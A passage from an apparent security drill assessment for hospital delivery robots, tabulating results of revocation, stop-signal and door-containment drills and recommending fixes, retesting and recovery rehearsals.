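| Server down | Other robots locked out within 30 minutes | 0 | 4 (fail) | Some robots renew their credentials too late |
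| Session open | Enforcement of the revocation | 10 s | 540 s (fail) | The controller checks only new connections |
| Robot ignores orders | Enforcement by the safety controller | 2 s | 1.8 s | The main computer can block the stop signal |
| Stop receiver also disconnected | Time until the corridor door is shut | 13 s | Door reopened (fail) | The door's adapter reverses the containment command |

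The hospital should fix the open session and the hatch first, because each would give an intruder about nine or ten more minutes of access. The slow decision may need only a clearer written rule. Locking out the four robots is a different kind of failure, because the hospital loses their work and no one is safer. After each repair, the assessor should repeat both the failed drill and the normal one, because the repair could cause a new problem. For example, a shorter expiry time at the hatch could also lock out uncompromised robots during a brief outage.

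The hospital should repeat the drills after a software update, a network change or the arrival of a new robot model. It should also rehearse a recovery by wiping a spare robot and timing each step until its first delivery. NIST recommends involving suppliers in exercises, which makes sense here because the hospital may need a signed image from the maker in the middle of the night.
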